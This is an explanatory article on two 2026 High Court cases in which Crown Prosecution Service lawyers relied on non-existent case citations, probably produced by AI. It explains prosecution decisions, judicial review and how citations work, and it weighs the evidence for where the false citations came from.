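# The Crown Prosecution Service's second fictitious case citation in the High Court (R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions, 2026)

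## Background: the CPS, judicial review and how English cases are cited

On 29 October 2026, in *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, the High Court of England and Wales dismissed a challenge to the prosecution of a child. The prosecutor's written record of the decision to continue the case had relied three times on a Court of Appeal judgment, *R v J*, that does not exist. The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the outcome (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*).

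### The CPS and its test for prosecuting

The prosecutor worked for the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecution service in England and Wales. Earlier in 2026, the CPS had admitted citing invented cases in an extradition appeal. Parliament created the service with the Prosecution of Offences Act 1985. Until then, the police had run most prosecutions. Hill (2023), then head of the service, explained in *The law in action*, a lecture to Oxford law students, that the Act moved the decision to prosecute to lawyers in a single authority, who were to make it independently and in the same way everywhere. In the year to March 2026, the CPS prosecuted over 485,000 cases with a staff of more than 8,000, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026* (2026).

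The police investigate crimes and make arrests. The CPS advises them, chooses the charges in serious or complex cases, prepares cases for court and presents them there. It does not decide who is guilty, as its *What we do (and what we don't do)* explains. The Director of Public Prosecutions (DPP), currently Stephen Parkinson, heads the CPS. The DPP acts independently, under the superintendence of the Attorney General, who answers to Parliament for the work of the CPS. A person who challenges a CPS decision in the High Court sues the DPP, so the case title names the DPP rather than the prosecutor who made the decision.

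Prosecutors decide whether to prosecute by applying a two-stage test published in the CPS's *Code for Crown Prosecutors*. A case must normally pass both stages. The DPP issues the Code, now in its eighth edition, under the 1985 Act.

At the evidential stage, the prosecutor asks whether there is enough evidence for a "realistic prospect of conviction", meaning that a reasonable and impartial court, properly directed on the law, would be more likely than not to convict. This is lower than the trial standard, under which a court may convict only if it is sure. A case that fails at this stage cannot go ahead, however serious the allegation. The prosecutor must also consider the likely defence and get the law right, because a prosecutor who misunderstands the law will misjudge what a properly directed court would do.

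At the public interest stage, the prosecutor asks whether a prosecution is required once there is enough evidence for one. The Code sets out seven questions, which cover the seriousness of the offence, the suspect's culpability, the harm to the victim, the suspect's age and maturity, the effect on the community, whether prosecution is a proportionate response, and whether sources of information need protection. The age of a suspect under 18 carries "significant weight", and the starting point is that the younger the suspect, the less likely it is that a prosecution is required. Prosecutors must also consider the child's welfare and whether a prosecution would damage the child's prospects out of proportion to the offending. A serious offence can still justify prosecuting a child. At the other end of the scale, Hill gave the example of an 11-year-old who steals a chocolate bar for the first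 time, which falls under the Theft Act but may not require prosecution.

After charge, prosecutors must keep each case under review as it develops, and they may continue the prosecution only if it still passes the test. The challenge in *LYC* was to a decision to continue a prosecution.

The CPS also publishes guidance on particular offences and kinds of suspect, which ran to more than 300 documents when Hill spoke. Prosecutors must follow it unless there are exceptional circumstances. The guidance supplements the law but cannot change it, so a prosecutor can go wrong either by departing from the guidance or by misstating the law.

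### Why a statement of law needs an authority

English criminal law comes partly from Acts of Parliament and partly from judges' decisions. Acts often leave their key words undefined. For instance, the Offences Against the Person Act 1861 makes it a crime to cause someone "actual bodily harm", but the courts settled what that means. In Hill's summary, the harm must be "more than transient or trifling". A prosecutor who wants to know whether a bruise is enough has to read cases as well as the Act.

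Judges' decisions have this force because of the doctrine of precedent. When a higher court's decision rests on its ruling on a point of law, the courts below it must follow that ruling in later cases. The Supreme Court, which replaced a committee of judges in the House of Lords in October 2009, is at the top. Below it are the Court of Appeal, then the High Court, and then the Crown Court and the magistrates' courts, which include the youth courts where most child defendants stand trial. A court may be persuaded by a judge's passing remarks, or by the decisions of lower courts or courts abroad, but it does not have to follow them.

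A lawyer who states a rule of law also cites the authority for it, which is the earlier decision or statute the rule comes from. A reader can then check whether the court really laid down the rule, whether the decision is binding, and whether a later court has overruled it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025* (2025) applies this principle to its own text, stating that it does not have the force of law and that, where it matters, the parties should refer the court to the rule or case itself.

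A false citation refers to a case that does not exist, or to a real case that does not support the point it is cited for. Readers cannot use it to check the statement of law, which may still be correct.

### How to read a citation

The prosecutor in *LYC* later said the intended case was *R v JTB* [2009] UKHL 20, a real House of Lords decision. R stands for Rex or Regina, the King or Queen, in whose name the state prosecutes. The initials JTB replace the defendant's name.

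In *R v JTB* [2009] UKHL 20, the part after the case name is the neutral citation, the judgment's official reference. The year in square brackets is the year of the judgment, UKHL is the United Kingdom House of Lords, and 20 is the judgment's serial number in that court's sequence for 2009. English courts have used this system since 2001, and "neutral" means that the reference does not depend on any publisher. The older kind of reference gives a page in a printed series. *R v JTB* also has one of these, [2009] 1 AC 1310, which is page 1310 in the first 2009 volume of Appeal Cases.

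The same scheme covers the other courts, with a different abbreviation for each. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) gives the reference that appeared in the CPS's written record, and it can be set beside two real ones:

| Case | Neutral citation | Court | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R v JTB* | [2009] UKHL 20 | House of Lords | Yes |
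| *R v J* | [2024] EWCA Crim 3529 | Court of Appeal of England and Wales, Criminal Division | No |
| *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* | [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin) | High Court of England and Wales, Administrative Court | Yes |

The reference to *R v J* has all its parts in the right order and names a court whose decisions bind the youth courts. It would have seemed a strong and recent authority to someone who did not look it up.

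The National Archives and BAILII, the British and Irish Legal Information Institute, both publish judgments on free websites, and the Guide directs its readers to both. *R v JTB* is on BAILII under its neutral citation. The decision cited as *R v J* does not exist, as both sides agreed by the time of the High Court's judgment.

In artificial intelligence (AI), a hallucination is false content that a system presents as fact. In legal work it is often a judgment that no court gave, with a realistic case name and a correctly formatted citation.

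A false citation can be an AI hallucination, but people also misremember and miscopy references. Bot Mutiny found no mention of AI in the *LYC* judgment. EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) attributes the AI explanation to the Guardian, which reported that an AI-generated search summary may have supplied the reference.

### Judicial review

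A prosecutor's decision to prosecute cannot be appealed to a court, so the child's lawyers asked for judicial review, in which the High Court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* describes it as a challenge to how the body reached its decision, "rather than the rights and wrongs of the conclusion". If a claim against the CPS succeeds, the court quashes the decision and may direct the CPS to reconsider it, but does not substitute its own. The CPS can then reach the same decision again, provided it does so lawfully.

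Because the case is a judicial review, the claim in the High Court's *LYC -v- The Director of Public Prosecutions (anonymity order)* (2026) is by "The King on the application of LYC", which lawyers shorten to *R (LYC)*. The King's part is a formality. LYC is the claimant, under initials that protect the identity of the children involved, and the DPP is the defendant.

A claimant has to put forward grounds, the separate legal reasons for saying that the decision was unlawful. The court rules on each of them. CPS guidance on challenges to its own decisions sets out the main categories:

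- the prosecutor misunderstood or misapplied the law
- the prosecutor did not consider the evidence properly
- the prosecutor did not follow CPS policy
- there was fraud or corruption
- the prosecutor failed to take account of previous judicial decisions.

The guidance traces the *Wednesbury* principles to a 1947 case about a cinema company. Under these principles, a court can intervene if the decision-maker considered something irrelevant, failed to consider something relevant, or made a decision so unreasonable that no reasonable authority would have made it.

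Claims against prosecutors rarely succeed. Judges have described their intervention in prosecutors' decisions as "very rare indeed" and as a "highly exceptional remedy", citing the prosecutor's constitutional independence and professional experience in judging how a case would go at trial. A decision to prosecute is harder to challenge than a decision not to prosecute. The latter is final, whereas a defendant who has been charged can still fight the case in the criminal court, including by arguing that the evidence is too weak or that the prosecution is an abuse of the court's process.

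The judges defer much less on questions of law. In *Torpey v DPP* (2019), the claimant's son died when the moped he was riding crashed during a police pursuit, and the CPS decided not to prosecute the officer. The reviewing prosecutor reasoned that none of the officer's earlier driving was relevant to the collision. The High Court held that this view of causation was too narrow. The judges said that interpreting the criminal law "lies within the expertise of this court", so the prosecutor's experience carried less weight. By the same reasoning, the High Court can examine for itself any legal proposition that a prosecutor gives in support of a decision, whether or not the authority cited for it is real.

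A decision can cite a genuine authority and still get the law wrong. *R v DPP, ex parte Jones* (2000) concerned a labourer killed on his first day at work. The DPP had correctly stated the test for gross negligence manslaughter from the leading case, *Adomako*. That test is objective, but the DPP's conclusions depended on what the suspect had personally thought about the danger, and the High Court found that the DPP had misapplied the law.

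### Permission and the "rolled-up" hearing

Judicial review normally has two stages. The claimant first needs the court's permission. If the court gives it, the claim goes to a full hearing on the grounds the court has allowed. The first stage is meant to stop claims without merit from hampering government and wasting the court's time, as Brasted, Marlow and colleagues (2025) explain in *Public and Administrative Law 2025*. The court refuses permission for any ground that is not arguable. In June 2026, for example, a judge refused the brothers Andrew and Tristan Tate permission to challenge the CPS's decision not to disclose who their complainants were in extradition proceedings, having found neither of their two grounds arguable, according to Solicitors Journal's *High Court refuses Tate brothers permission for judicial review*.

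A judge who reads the papers at this stage can grant permission, refuse it, or call the parties to a hearing on permission. ALBA's *Permission Applications and Responses* (2021), a seminar paper for public lawyers, describes a fourth option, a "rolled-up" hearing, where the court deals with permission and the full claim together. This suits cases that need a quick and final answer, but the defendant must prepare a complete case when a short summary would often have been enough. Local Government Lawyer reported that Mr Justice Chamberlain's guidance in *Al-Haq* makes that extra work one of the factors to weigh.

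Claimants sometimes win at these hearings. In *R (Worsley) v Tameside Magistrates' Court*, reported in Solicitors Journal, Mrs Justice Hill granted permission on both grounds in July 2026 and quashed a conviction because the magistrates had announced a guilty verdict before hearing any closing speeches.

The anonymity order in *LYC*, dated 15 July 2026, also set a timetable, because the judge thought it desirable to settle the question of permission before the child's criminal trial began. Two judges held a rolled-up hearing on 20 October. They ruled the ground about the false citation unarguable. They granted permission on two other grounds because these were arguable, then dismissed the claim because they failed after full argument, which is quite an ordinary outcome at a rolled-up hearing.

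## The prosecution of a child and the case that did not exist

### From arrest to the decision to continue

In April 2024, police arrested the child in *LYC* over an alleged offence from when the child was 11. Eighteen months later, in October 2025, the CPS decided to charge the child, who was by then 14. The High Court order of July 2026 describes the charge as rape of a child under 13.

In February 2026 the child's solicitors asked the CPS to review its decision, according to Bot Mutiny's chronology, which is taken from the judgment. The child's lawyers argued that the CPS had taken too little account of the views of social workers, youth workers and a forensic psychologist, according to *Åklagare hänvisade till påhittad dom* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish news report that draws on the Guardian.

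Such views matter most at the public interest stage of the prosecutor's test, where a prosecutor who has never met the child depends heavily on professionals who have. Under the CPS's *Children as suspects and defendants*, the key considerations include the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration". They also include a 1933 Act requiring every court to have regard to a child's welfare, and a 1998 Act making the prevention of offending by children the main aim of the youth justice system.

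On 21 April 2026 a Senior Crown Prosecutor in the CPS unit for rape and other serious sexual offences decided that the case should continue, and compiled the written record of her decision. In it she cited *R v J* three times as the source of principles she was applying. EconoTimes reproduces her reference as "CPS – R v J [2024] EWCA Crim 3529". The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision on 27 April.

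### The claim and the late disclosure

By mid-July the child's lawyers had taken the matter to the High Court. Mr Justice MacDonald, who made the anonymity order on 15 July, described their grounds as "centring on a failure to consider relevant factors and procedural error". He said they were challenging the decision to charge, but the judges who heard the case in October dealt with the decision to continue the prosecution, which is why the April record mattered so much.

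Anonymity is an exception to open justice, the principle that courts work in public and name the parties. MacDonald held that anonymity was strictly necessary here. Statute already protects the identities of the children in the youth court, and naming the claimant or the claimant's family in the High Court would have undone that protection. The order therefore covers any detail likely to identify them.

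The youth court trial was due to start on 6 November. Under MacDonald's timetable, the DPP had until 7 August to file a response, the claimant had until 21 August to reply, and the papers were to reach a judge by 16 October.

The CPS emailed the written record to the claimant's lawyers on 7 October, more than five months after the prosecutor compiled it and only 13 days before the hearing. The lawyers had drafted their first four grounds without it. When they read it, they found the three references to *R v J*.

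In a witness statement made on 15 October, the prosecutor said that the citation was an error and that she had been referring to *R v JTB*.

Her correction, which gave *R v JTB* as the real source, gave the claimant a new argument. On 16 October the claimant's lawyers applied to add a fifth ground, contending that the principles in the record were not in that judgment. According to the judges' summary, which Rose quotes, the ground also contended that the principles were contrary to CPS guidance and wrong in law. On the claimant's case, the prosecutor had replaced a judgment that does not exist with one that does not support the point, and either would be a false citation.

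The application went in on a Friday and the hearing was on the following Tuesday.

### The result on each ground

Lord Justice Holgate and Mr Justice Wall heard the case on 20 October as a Divisional Court, a High Court bench of two or more judges, and gave judgment on 29 October.

| Ground | Permission | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Granted | Failed after full argument |
| 2 | Granted | Failed after full argument |
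| 3 | Refused as unarguable | The claimant accepted that it had fallen away once the CPS disclosed the written record |
| 4 | Refused as unarguable | Went no further |
| 5 (the false citation) | Unarguable | The judges refused to let the claimant add it to the claim |

The press accounts list these results by ground number and mostly omit what the first four grounds were. Together, those grounds must have covered the complaints about relevant factors and procedure that MacDonald described in July. Ground 3 was probably a complaint about missing reasons or documents, since disclosure was enough to dispose of it.

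The claimant lost ground 3 through that concession, but the document that removed the ground also contained the false citation. The CPS handed the document over during the litigation. If the family had not sued, they and everyone else outside the CPS might never have seen it.

The judges dealt with ground 5 briefly because they had already rejected the claimant's criticisms of the principles themselves when deciding the rest of the case. Rose adds that they did not indicate any action over the citation.

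### A decision record, not a legal argument

Many readers of the coverage will have pictured a lawyer addressing the High Court and relying on an invented case. In Rose's headline, the CPS puts the case "before High Court". Stenlund describes it as part of the legal argument defending the decision to prosecute. The Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, in *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), similarly describes the prosecutor appearing for the prosecution and relying on the case in detail to support her position. All three reports name or link to the same judgment or the same Guardian article, and the Guardian's wording may have encouraged this impression. A blog post by guestposter (2026), *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, quotes the Guardian as saying that the prosecutor was "representing" the CPS and referred to the case "during a dispute".

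The chronology suggests otherwise, because the prosecutor wrote the citation into the record on 21 April, months before MacDonald's order. Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes describe her role in the High Court case as the person who had made the decision and later as a witness explaining it. Neither reports that the DPP's lawyers cited *R v J* in their arguments to the judges.

The timing of the discovery supports this. The DPP's response was due by 7 August. If it had relied on *R v J*, the claimant's lawyers would have had two months to look the case up, yet the false citation became an issue only after they received the record in October. This is an inference from dates, which the response itself would confirm or refute.

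The headlines are still partly right. The judges did have the record, which cited a fictitious case, before them as evidence of how the CPS had reached its decision. But the record's author had disowned the reference five days before the hearing. According to the published accounts, nobody asked the judges to treat *R v J* as law.

The distinction affects who was exposed to the error. When a lawyer cites a case in argument, an opponent and a judge both have reason to look it up, and the lawyer has a duty not to mislead the court. No opponent or judge reads a decision record when it is written. In this case, the record supported a decision to keep a child on trial for a grave offence, and the child's lawyers could not test it for more than five months.

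Brian Flanagan, an associate professor of law at Maynooth University in Ireland, studies judges' use of AI. In remarks to the Guardian that Bot Mutiny reproduces, he called it "a serious failure" that a non-existent case had served as "a legal source to argue for the prosecution of a child". He thought the failure was worse because the lawyer works for the state, and "the power of the state is immense".

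### What the judges called "unsatisfactory"

The most quoted word in the judgment, "unsatisfactory", is ambiguous because it could describe either the prosecutor's witness statement or the use of the non-existent case. The judges first acknowledged the criticisms that the claimant's barrister had made of the statement, which they described as "seeking to explain how the non-existent case" came into use. Their next sentence begins "This was unsatisfactory, but does it matter for the outcome", and they answered that it did not.

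"This" could mean the explanation, because the witness statement is the main subject of the previous sentence and the barrister was criticising it. EconoTimes, Bot Mutiny and Stenlund read the passage this way, and so does the Guardian in the extract that guestposter quotes.

It could also mean the reliance on a case that does not exist. Rose reads it this way in the opening sentence, which says that the CPS cited a fictitious authority and that the court decided that "while 'unsatisfactory'", this did not matter to the outcome. The rest of the judges' sentence supports this reading, because they went on to ask whether "it" mattered to a challenge to the decision to continue the prosecution. The prosecutor made that decision in April and her statement in October, so a poor explanation could hardly have affected the decision, whereas a false authority in the record might have. The judges then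 turned straight to the principles the prosecutor had drawn from *R v J* and did not return to the quality of her evidence.

Counting press reports does not help much here, because several rely on the Guardian's account, and the Guardian's sentence is imprecise on this point. In guestposter's extract, the judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" and an expert called it a "serious failure". Flanagan's full remark shows that he was talking about the use of the case. If the sentence misrepresented what he was criticising, it may also have misrepresented what the judges were criticising.

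The grammar slightly favours reading "unsatisfactory" as a description of the explanation, while the logic slightly favours the reliance. The judges may well have meant the whole episode. The reading affects how much they were criticising the prosecutor personally. If they meant the explanation, they were faulting evidence that a public official gave to the High Court six months after the original mistake, whereas criticism of the reliance would cover only the mistake, which the CPS had already conceded. Under either reading, the judges did not find that she had been dishonest. It is also unclear how far they agreed with the barrister, because "acknowledge" is a weaker word than "accept".

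### The CPS's account and the evidence for an AI origin

The judges recorded the prosecutor's correction, but they did not say how the reference got into the record and did not mention AI. This is a little surprising, since they described her witness statement as an attempt to explain how it got there. They did not repeat anything she may have written in it about her research.

According to Bot Mutiny, a CPS spokesperson told the Guardian that the service had "identified an error had occurred from conducting legal research using the internet". It had carried out an internal review and shared the lessons, "including that case law must be cited from trusted legal sources". The CPS also told the newspaper that it has a strict AI policy, under which staff do not use AI to make legal decisions and a human must check for accuracy. In the quoted remarks, the CPS neither confirmed nor denied that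 AI produced this citation, although it would have had an obvious reason to deny it if it believed AI had nothing to do with the error.

The claim that AI was the source comes from the Guardian, which, in the extract that guestposter quotes, "understands" that the reference "came from an AI response generated during an internet search". British newspapers use "understands" for information that they trust but do not attribute to a named source. The response would be an AI search answer, which is text that a language model writes and a search engine shows with or above its ordinary results.

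The claim became firmer as others repeated it. EconoTimes reported cautiously that a search "may have returned" such a summary. Закон і Бізнес attributes the claim to the newspaper in its article, but its headline states that the prosecutor quoted an AI invention in court. Stenlund's introduction states as fact that AI made the case up, although the article then describes this only as reported. These articles all repeat one newspaper's information, so they are not further evidence for it.

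The citation itself is some independent evidence of where it came from. The reference [2024] EWCA Crim 3529 differs from [2009] UKHL 20 in year, court and number, and only the case name, "R v J", is the same. People who mistype or half-remember a reference usually keep part of it, and it is hard to turn one of these into the other by mistyping. The year, court and number probably came from something else. A language model can easily supply them, because it produces text in the form of a citation whether or not the judgment exists.

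The "CPS –" before the case name is also odd, because English case names and neutral citations do not include such a prefix. It resembles the title of a web page or search result, which would fit the CPS's account of internet research, but it could just as well be the prosecutor's own shorthand.

She might instead have copied the incorrect reference from a website or an earlier document, in which case AI might have been involved only indirectly or not at all. No published account includes the name of the search engine, her search terms or the answer she saw.

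Her statement that she meant *R v JTB* is compatible with her having used an AI search answer. She may have had the House of Lords case in mind, searched for it or for the principles she associated with it, and copied down the wrong reference. Or she may have taken both the principles and the reference from the search, and identified *R v JTB* as the nearest real authority only once the claimant's lawyers had the record. The published passages do not show which happened, or whether the barrister's criticisms of the statement were about this.

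An AI search answer seems the most likely source of the citation. The Guardian's information is specific, the CPS's statement is consistent with it, and the form of the citation is hard to explain as an ordinary mistake. But the only direct evidence is an unattributed report in one newspaper, and no court has made a finding on it.

### After the judgment

The ruling left the decision of 21 April in place, with the youth court trial eight days away. No account of the trial, or of any appeal against the High Court's decision, has emerged. This absence is weak evidence of what happened, because the restrictions that protect children in the youth courts keep most of their cases out of the news.

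The press accounts carry only one comment from the CPS, its statement to the Guardian. They do not report that the CPS has published its internal review or said whether the reviewers checked other decision records for false citations. According to Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes, the Guardian counts *LYC* as the second known CPS case of this kind, after the extradition appeal.

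## The earlier extradition case and how two false citations spread

The first known case began in June 2025, when the CPS was opposing High Court appeals by two people whom Romania wanted back to serve short prison sentences. District judges had ordered their extradition that spring, and the CPS was acting for the Romanian courts that had requested it. In *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*, Mr Justice Sweeting (2026) dismissed both appeals on 8 July 2026 and added a twelve-paragraph postscript about two non-existent authorities cited in the CPS's papers.

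### What the invented cases were cited for

Under the Extradition Act 2003, a person already sentenced by a foreign court can be extradited only if the sentence is at least four months. A Romanian court had given Tobosaru three months for each of two offences of selling fireworks without a licence, and had merged these into a total of four months. By the time of the appeal, Romania accepted that only one of the sales, a box of 20 firecrackers, would also have been a crime in England. Romania wanted the other appellant, Tofan, under two warrants. He appealed only over the second, which carried terms of two and three months, a total of five. None of the separate terms in dispute reached four months, so the main issue in both appeals was whether the judge should apply the threshold to each term or to the total.

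The House of Lords had answered that question in *Pilecki v Poland* (2008), holding that the total counts. The appellants argued that *Pilecki* was no longer good law because the Lords had wrongly assumed that a principle of EU law governed how to read the Act, and the Supreme Court had rejected that assumption in *Assange* (2012).

To answer that argument, the CPS needed later decisions in which judges had continued to apply *Pilecki*. Among the cases it cited were *Vlad v Romania*, under the reference [2017] EWHC 2060 (Admin), and *Jeziorski v Poland*, under the reference [2019] EWHC 3885 (Admin). Both were dated after *Assange*, so they would have been useful if they had been real.

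The CPS had a genuine authority from after 2012 in its own papers, because the district judge had cited *Horbacz* [2019] EWHC 1071 (Admin) in the decision that Tobosaru was appealing against. In *Horbacz*, the High Court reviewed the cases since *Pilecki* and concluded that a court should take the aggregate sentence. Sweeting quoted *Horbacz* when he held that *Pilecki* is still binding.

The CPS was therefore right about the law, which may partly explain why the false citations lasted so long. A lawyer who knows that a proposition is correct has less reason to look up the cases cited for it.

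### From one document to the next

The two cases first appeared in the CPS's grounds of opposition, its written reasons for resisting the appeals, dated 3 June 2025. On 12 June, junior counsel for the CPS side (a barrister who is not a King's Counsel and usually works under one in a case like this) prepared another document, headed "Respondent Submissions", which included the same two cases. Sweeting describes the material as having been "carried forward", which suggests that it was copied from the first document rather than invented again in a second search.

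The High Court held in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* that lawyers who rely on other people's AI research must check it too. That ruling came six days before the second document, going by the date in The Conversation's *hallucinated cases are affecting lawyers careers*. Sweeting does not suggest that the barrister knew or suspected that AI had played any part in the CPS's grounds.

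In September 2025, Mrs Justice Williams gave permission for the appeals without a hearing. Nobody noticed the false citations in the submissions from the appellants' opponents. The citations did the appellants no harm at this stage, because Williams let the appeals go ahead. A refusal might have ended the appeals before any lawyer had a reason to look for *Vlad* or *Jeziorski*.

Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* quotes Matthew Lee, a barrister who keeps a tracker of AI hallucinations in the courts. He was concerned that a false case can become embedded in litigation as it passes between documents, and that later readers may then assume someone has checked it "simply because it has appeared more than once".

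The two June documents fit Lee's description well. One came from the CPS and the other from a barrister with an independent professional duty to get the law right, so a reader would naturally have assumed that two lawyers were vouching for the same cases. Both documents' citations came from a single unchecked source. But Sweeting does not record that Williams or anyone else reasoned this way, and Lee was describing a risk more than an established effect.

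### How the error came out

On 2 February 2026, eight days before the hearing, junior and leading counsel for the CPS side submitted their skeleton argument, the written outline of what a party will argue. It no longer cited *Vlad* or *Jeziorski*. By then, junior counsel had tried and failed to find them and had raised the problem with the CPS.

The barristers did not explain in the skeleton why they had left out the cases. The two June documents were still before the court, and a judge comparing them with the skeleton could not have known whether counsel had dropped the cases because they were false or because they were unnecessary to the argument.

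The appellants' lawyers had meanwhile also failed to find the two cases in the usual legal databases. They emailed the CPS on 3 February, eight months after the date of the grounds of opposition, and sent a letter on 5 February. The CPS admitted the error and apologised the next day. On 9 February, the day before the hearing, leading and junior counsel sent the court a note confirming that neither case existed. They said that nobody had included the citations in bad faith and that senior people at the CPS were looking into it.

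It is impossible to say whether the CPS side would have told the court unprompted, because the appellants' email came only a day after the skeleton, but the skeleton was the obvious place to do it. Sweeting's summary of the 9 February note does not mention that junior counsel had spotted the problem independently. At the start of the hearing, it appeared to Sweeting that only the appellants had spotted it.

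Press reports give two dates for the CPS's admission: February (Bot Mutiny, following the Guardian) and July (Rose). The CPS admitted to the court in February that the cases did not exist, but gave its explanation involving AI in March. The judgment in July made all of this public.

### The CPS's explanation

A Chief Crown Prosecutor gave the court a fuller account in a letter of 3 March 2026. The CPS said the citations were "likely to have originated from the use of artificial intelligence", but it mainly blamed the reviewing lawyer, who had not properly checked the document before the CPS filed and served it. It described this human failure to verify the authorities as the "operative cause". It called the episode an isolated incident and denied any deliberate attempt to mislead.

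The Law Gazette reported that the CPS had been caught using AI "to compose court documents". This goes further than the letter, in which the CPS accepted that two citations had probably come from AI but, on Sweeting's account, did not say who or what had written the rest.

The CPS had good reason to emphasise checking. A lawyer who had searched for *Vlad* in any proper database would have caught the error, whether it came from a chatbot, a search engine or a colleague's old notes. But this emphasis leaves the origin of the error largely unexplained. Sweeting does not identify the AI tool or say whether CPS rules allowed its use for this work. Nor does he say whether the reviewing lawyer used it personally or received the text from someone else. The word "likely" suggests that the CPS had not established the origin for certain, even after what it called a full internal review.

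The explanation that one CPS lawyer lacked care also covers only the first failure, not a barrister's repetition of the citations nine days later or the silence in the skeleton argument.

The CPS told the court that senior managers had since examined 78 other cases conducted by the same lawyer, found no similar problems, and considered the lawyer's work otherwise good. It had reminded lawyers in its Extradition Unit of their duty, as officers of the court, to ensure written submissions are accurate. It had also reviewed its internal processes and shared the lessons more widely within the organisation. It planned to raise the matter with the barristers, on the basis that they had missed the error. It concluded that the risk of another such error was low.

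The 78-case review is the most substantial of these measures, but it offers reassurance about only one lawyer. Sweeting does not say how the reviewers checked the cases. If they looked up every authority, the clean result makes it unlikely that the lawyer routinely cited invented cases, though it does not rule out an occasional lapse. If the 78 cases were a random sample, a lawyer who cited an invented authority in about one case in 27 would still have a one in twenty chance of a clean result.

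In July, a CPS spokesperson said in a statement carried by Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) that the service had acted "to check no other cases were affected". On the evidence in the judgment, the other cases it checked were all one lawyer's, so the review could not reveal anything about other lawyers. If the false citations had come from a colleague, or from a way of working that others in the unit shared, the review would not have found more of them.

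### The second apology

The Chief Crown Prosecutor wrote the letter of 3 March on the mistaken basis that counsel had not identified the false citations until the appellants raised them. Junior counsel had told the CPS about the problem shortly before the appellants did. Sweeting repeated the mistake in his draft judgment, which the court circulated to the parties in confidence before publication. The CPS corrected its account in a letter of 9 June 2026 and apologised again.

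Drafts are usually circulated so that the lawyers can point out slips, and someone on the CPS side may well have noticed this one in the draft. Sweeting says only that the inaccuracy "subsequently transpired".

The mistake was much less serious than inventing two judgments, and it did not help the CPS. The true version reflected better on the CPS's side in one respect, because its own barrister had caught the false citations. It was worse in another, because people acting for the Romanian courts already knew about the false citations when they submitted a skeleton argument that did not mention them.

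The mistake also raises doubts about the internal review, which could have missed other things. The CPS had set out to establish how the error occurred, and it had received junior counsel's warning only weeks before the letter. Whoever prepared the letter either did not know about the warning or overlooked it. A judge's draft then repeated the letter's statement about counsel, much as counsel's submissions had repeated the citations of *Vlad* and *Jeziorski*. The court was relying on the CPS for facts about what had happened inside the CPS, and could not readily check them in a database.

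### The judge's response

Sweeting accepted the CPS's apology and its assurance that nobody had tried to mislead the court. The Law Gazette reports that he accepted two apologies, but he writes of "the apology". He imposed no sanction, and Legal Futures reported no indication that he had applied the *Ayinde* guidance on whether to take further action.

He held that the errors had had "no impact on argument or the court's judgment", because they came to light before the hearing. That seems right about the result, since he decided the *Pilecki* point against the appellants on real authorities, after hearing a King's Counsel argue it for them. But the errors still wasted time, because both sides had to search for cases that did not exist and the CPS had to explain itself to the court more than once.

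He still thought it necessary to describe the episode publicly because such an error might have had "serious consequences" in other circumstances. He did not say what those circumstances were. An appellant without a lawyer might not have known how to search for the cases, or might have assumed that anything the CPS cited was real. The consequences would have been worse if the false authorities had supported a wrong statement of law. In Tobosaru's case, the point they supported decided whether she would be sent to prison in Romania. Lee made a similar observation about the state citing non-existent cases in court when someone's liberty is at stake.

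Sweeting wrote that it would be "naive" not to expect more use of AI in legal work, and that this "may be both necessary and beneficial". He warned against using it without proper oversight, particularly for research.

### The two CPS cases compared

| | *Tobosaru* | *LYC* |
|---|---|---|
| False citations | Two High Court cases | One Court of Appeal case, cited three times |
| Where they appeared | Grounds of opposition and counsel's submissions, both addressed to the High Court | The written record of a prosecutor's decision |
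| Who noticed | Junior counsel for the CPS side, then the appellants' lawyers independently | The claimant's lawyers |
| Time before the error surfaced | About eight months | More than five months |
| CPS's explanation | Probably AI, with a human failure to check | A mistake in internet research; AI neither confirmed nor denied in its quoted remarks |
| Court's response | Accepted the CPS's apology and set out the events in a postscript | Called the matter "unsatisfactory" and held that it did not affect the outcome |

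The kind of document affected how the other side could discover the error. In *Tobosaru* the CPS sent the false citations to its opponents, who had reason to check them and could do so from June 2025, but did not report a problem until shortly before the hearing. In *LYC* the claimant's lawyers could not check the citation until the CPS disclosed the record, and they raised the problem within days.

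In the earlier case, the CPS told Sweeting that AI was the likely source and described its review in enough detail for him to publish the number of files. No comparable account of the *R v J* citation has appeared. One possible reason is that in *Tobosaru* the CPS had presented false authorities to the court as law and owed it an explanation, whereas in *LYC* the judges were asking whether a decision was lawful.

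In both cases, the first explanation led to a further problem. The March letter needed a correction, and the prosecutor's October statement prompted the claimant's lawyers to add a new ground.

### Seven weeks after the letter

The prosecutor in *LYC* compiled her record on 21 April 2026, seven weeks after the CPS told the High Court that the risk of recurrence was low. The measures in the letter had not stopped another CPS lawyer from relying on a case that does not exist. Even if "an isolated incident" had been accurate in March, it no longer was for the CPS as a whole.

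This does not mean the forecast was unreasonable when the CPS made it. Unlikely things sometimes happen, and two known cases are very few for a service with so large a caseload. The *LYC* prosecutor also worked in a different unit, and the CPS had directed its reminder at extradition lawyers. Sweeting does not say whether "recurrence" meant another error by the same lawyer, by the Extradition Unit or by anyone at the CPS. The 78-case review supports a forecast about the same lawyer fairly well, but hardly supports one about the whole CPS at all.

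The wider lessons the CPS said it had shared may not have reached the prosecutor by 21 April, or may have reached her and made no difference. Either way, according to EconoTimes, the CPS had already published a "vision" for AI in June 2025, the month of the two extradition documents. Under it, a suitably qualified and trained person should check AI output, and a named individual should be responsible for each use. If the Guardian is right about the origin of *R v J*, this was the second time a CPS lawyer had failed to make a check the service already expected.

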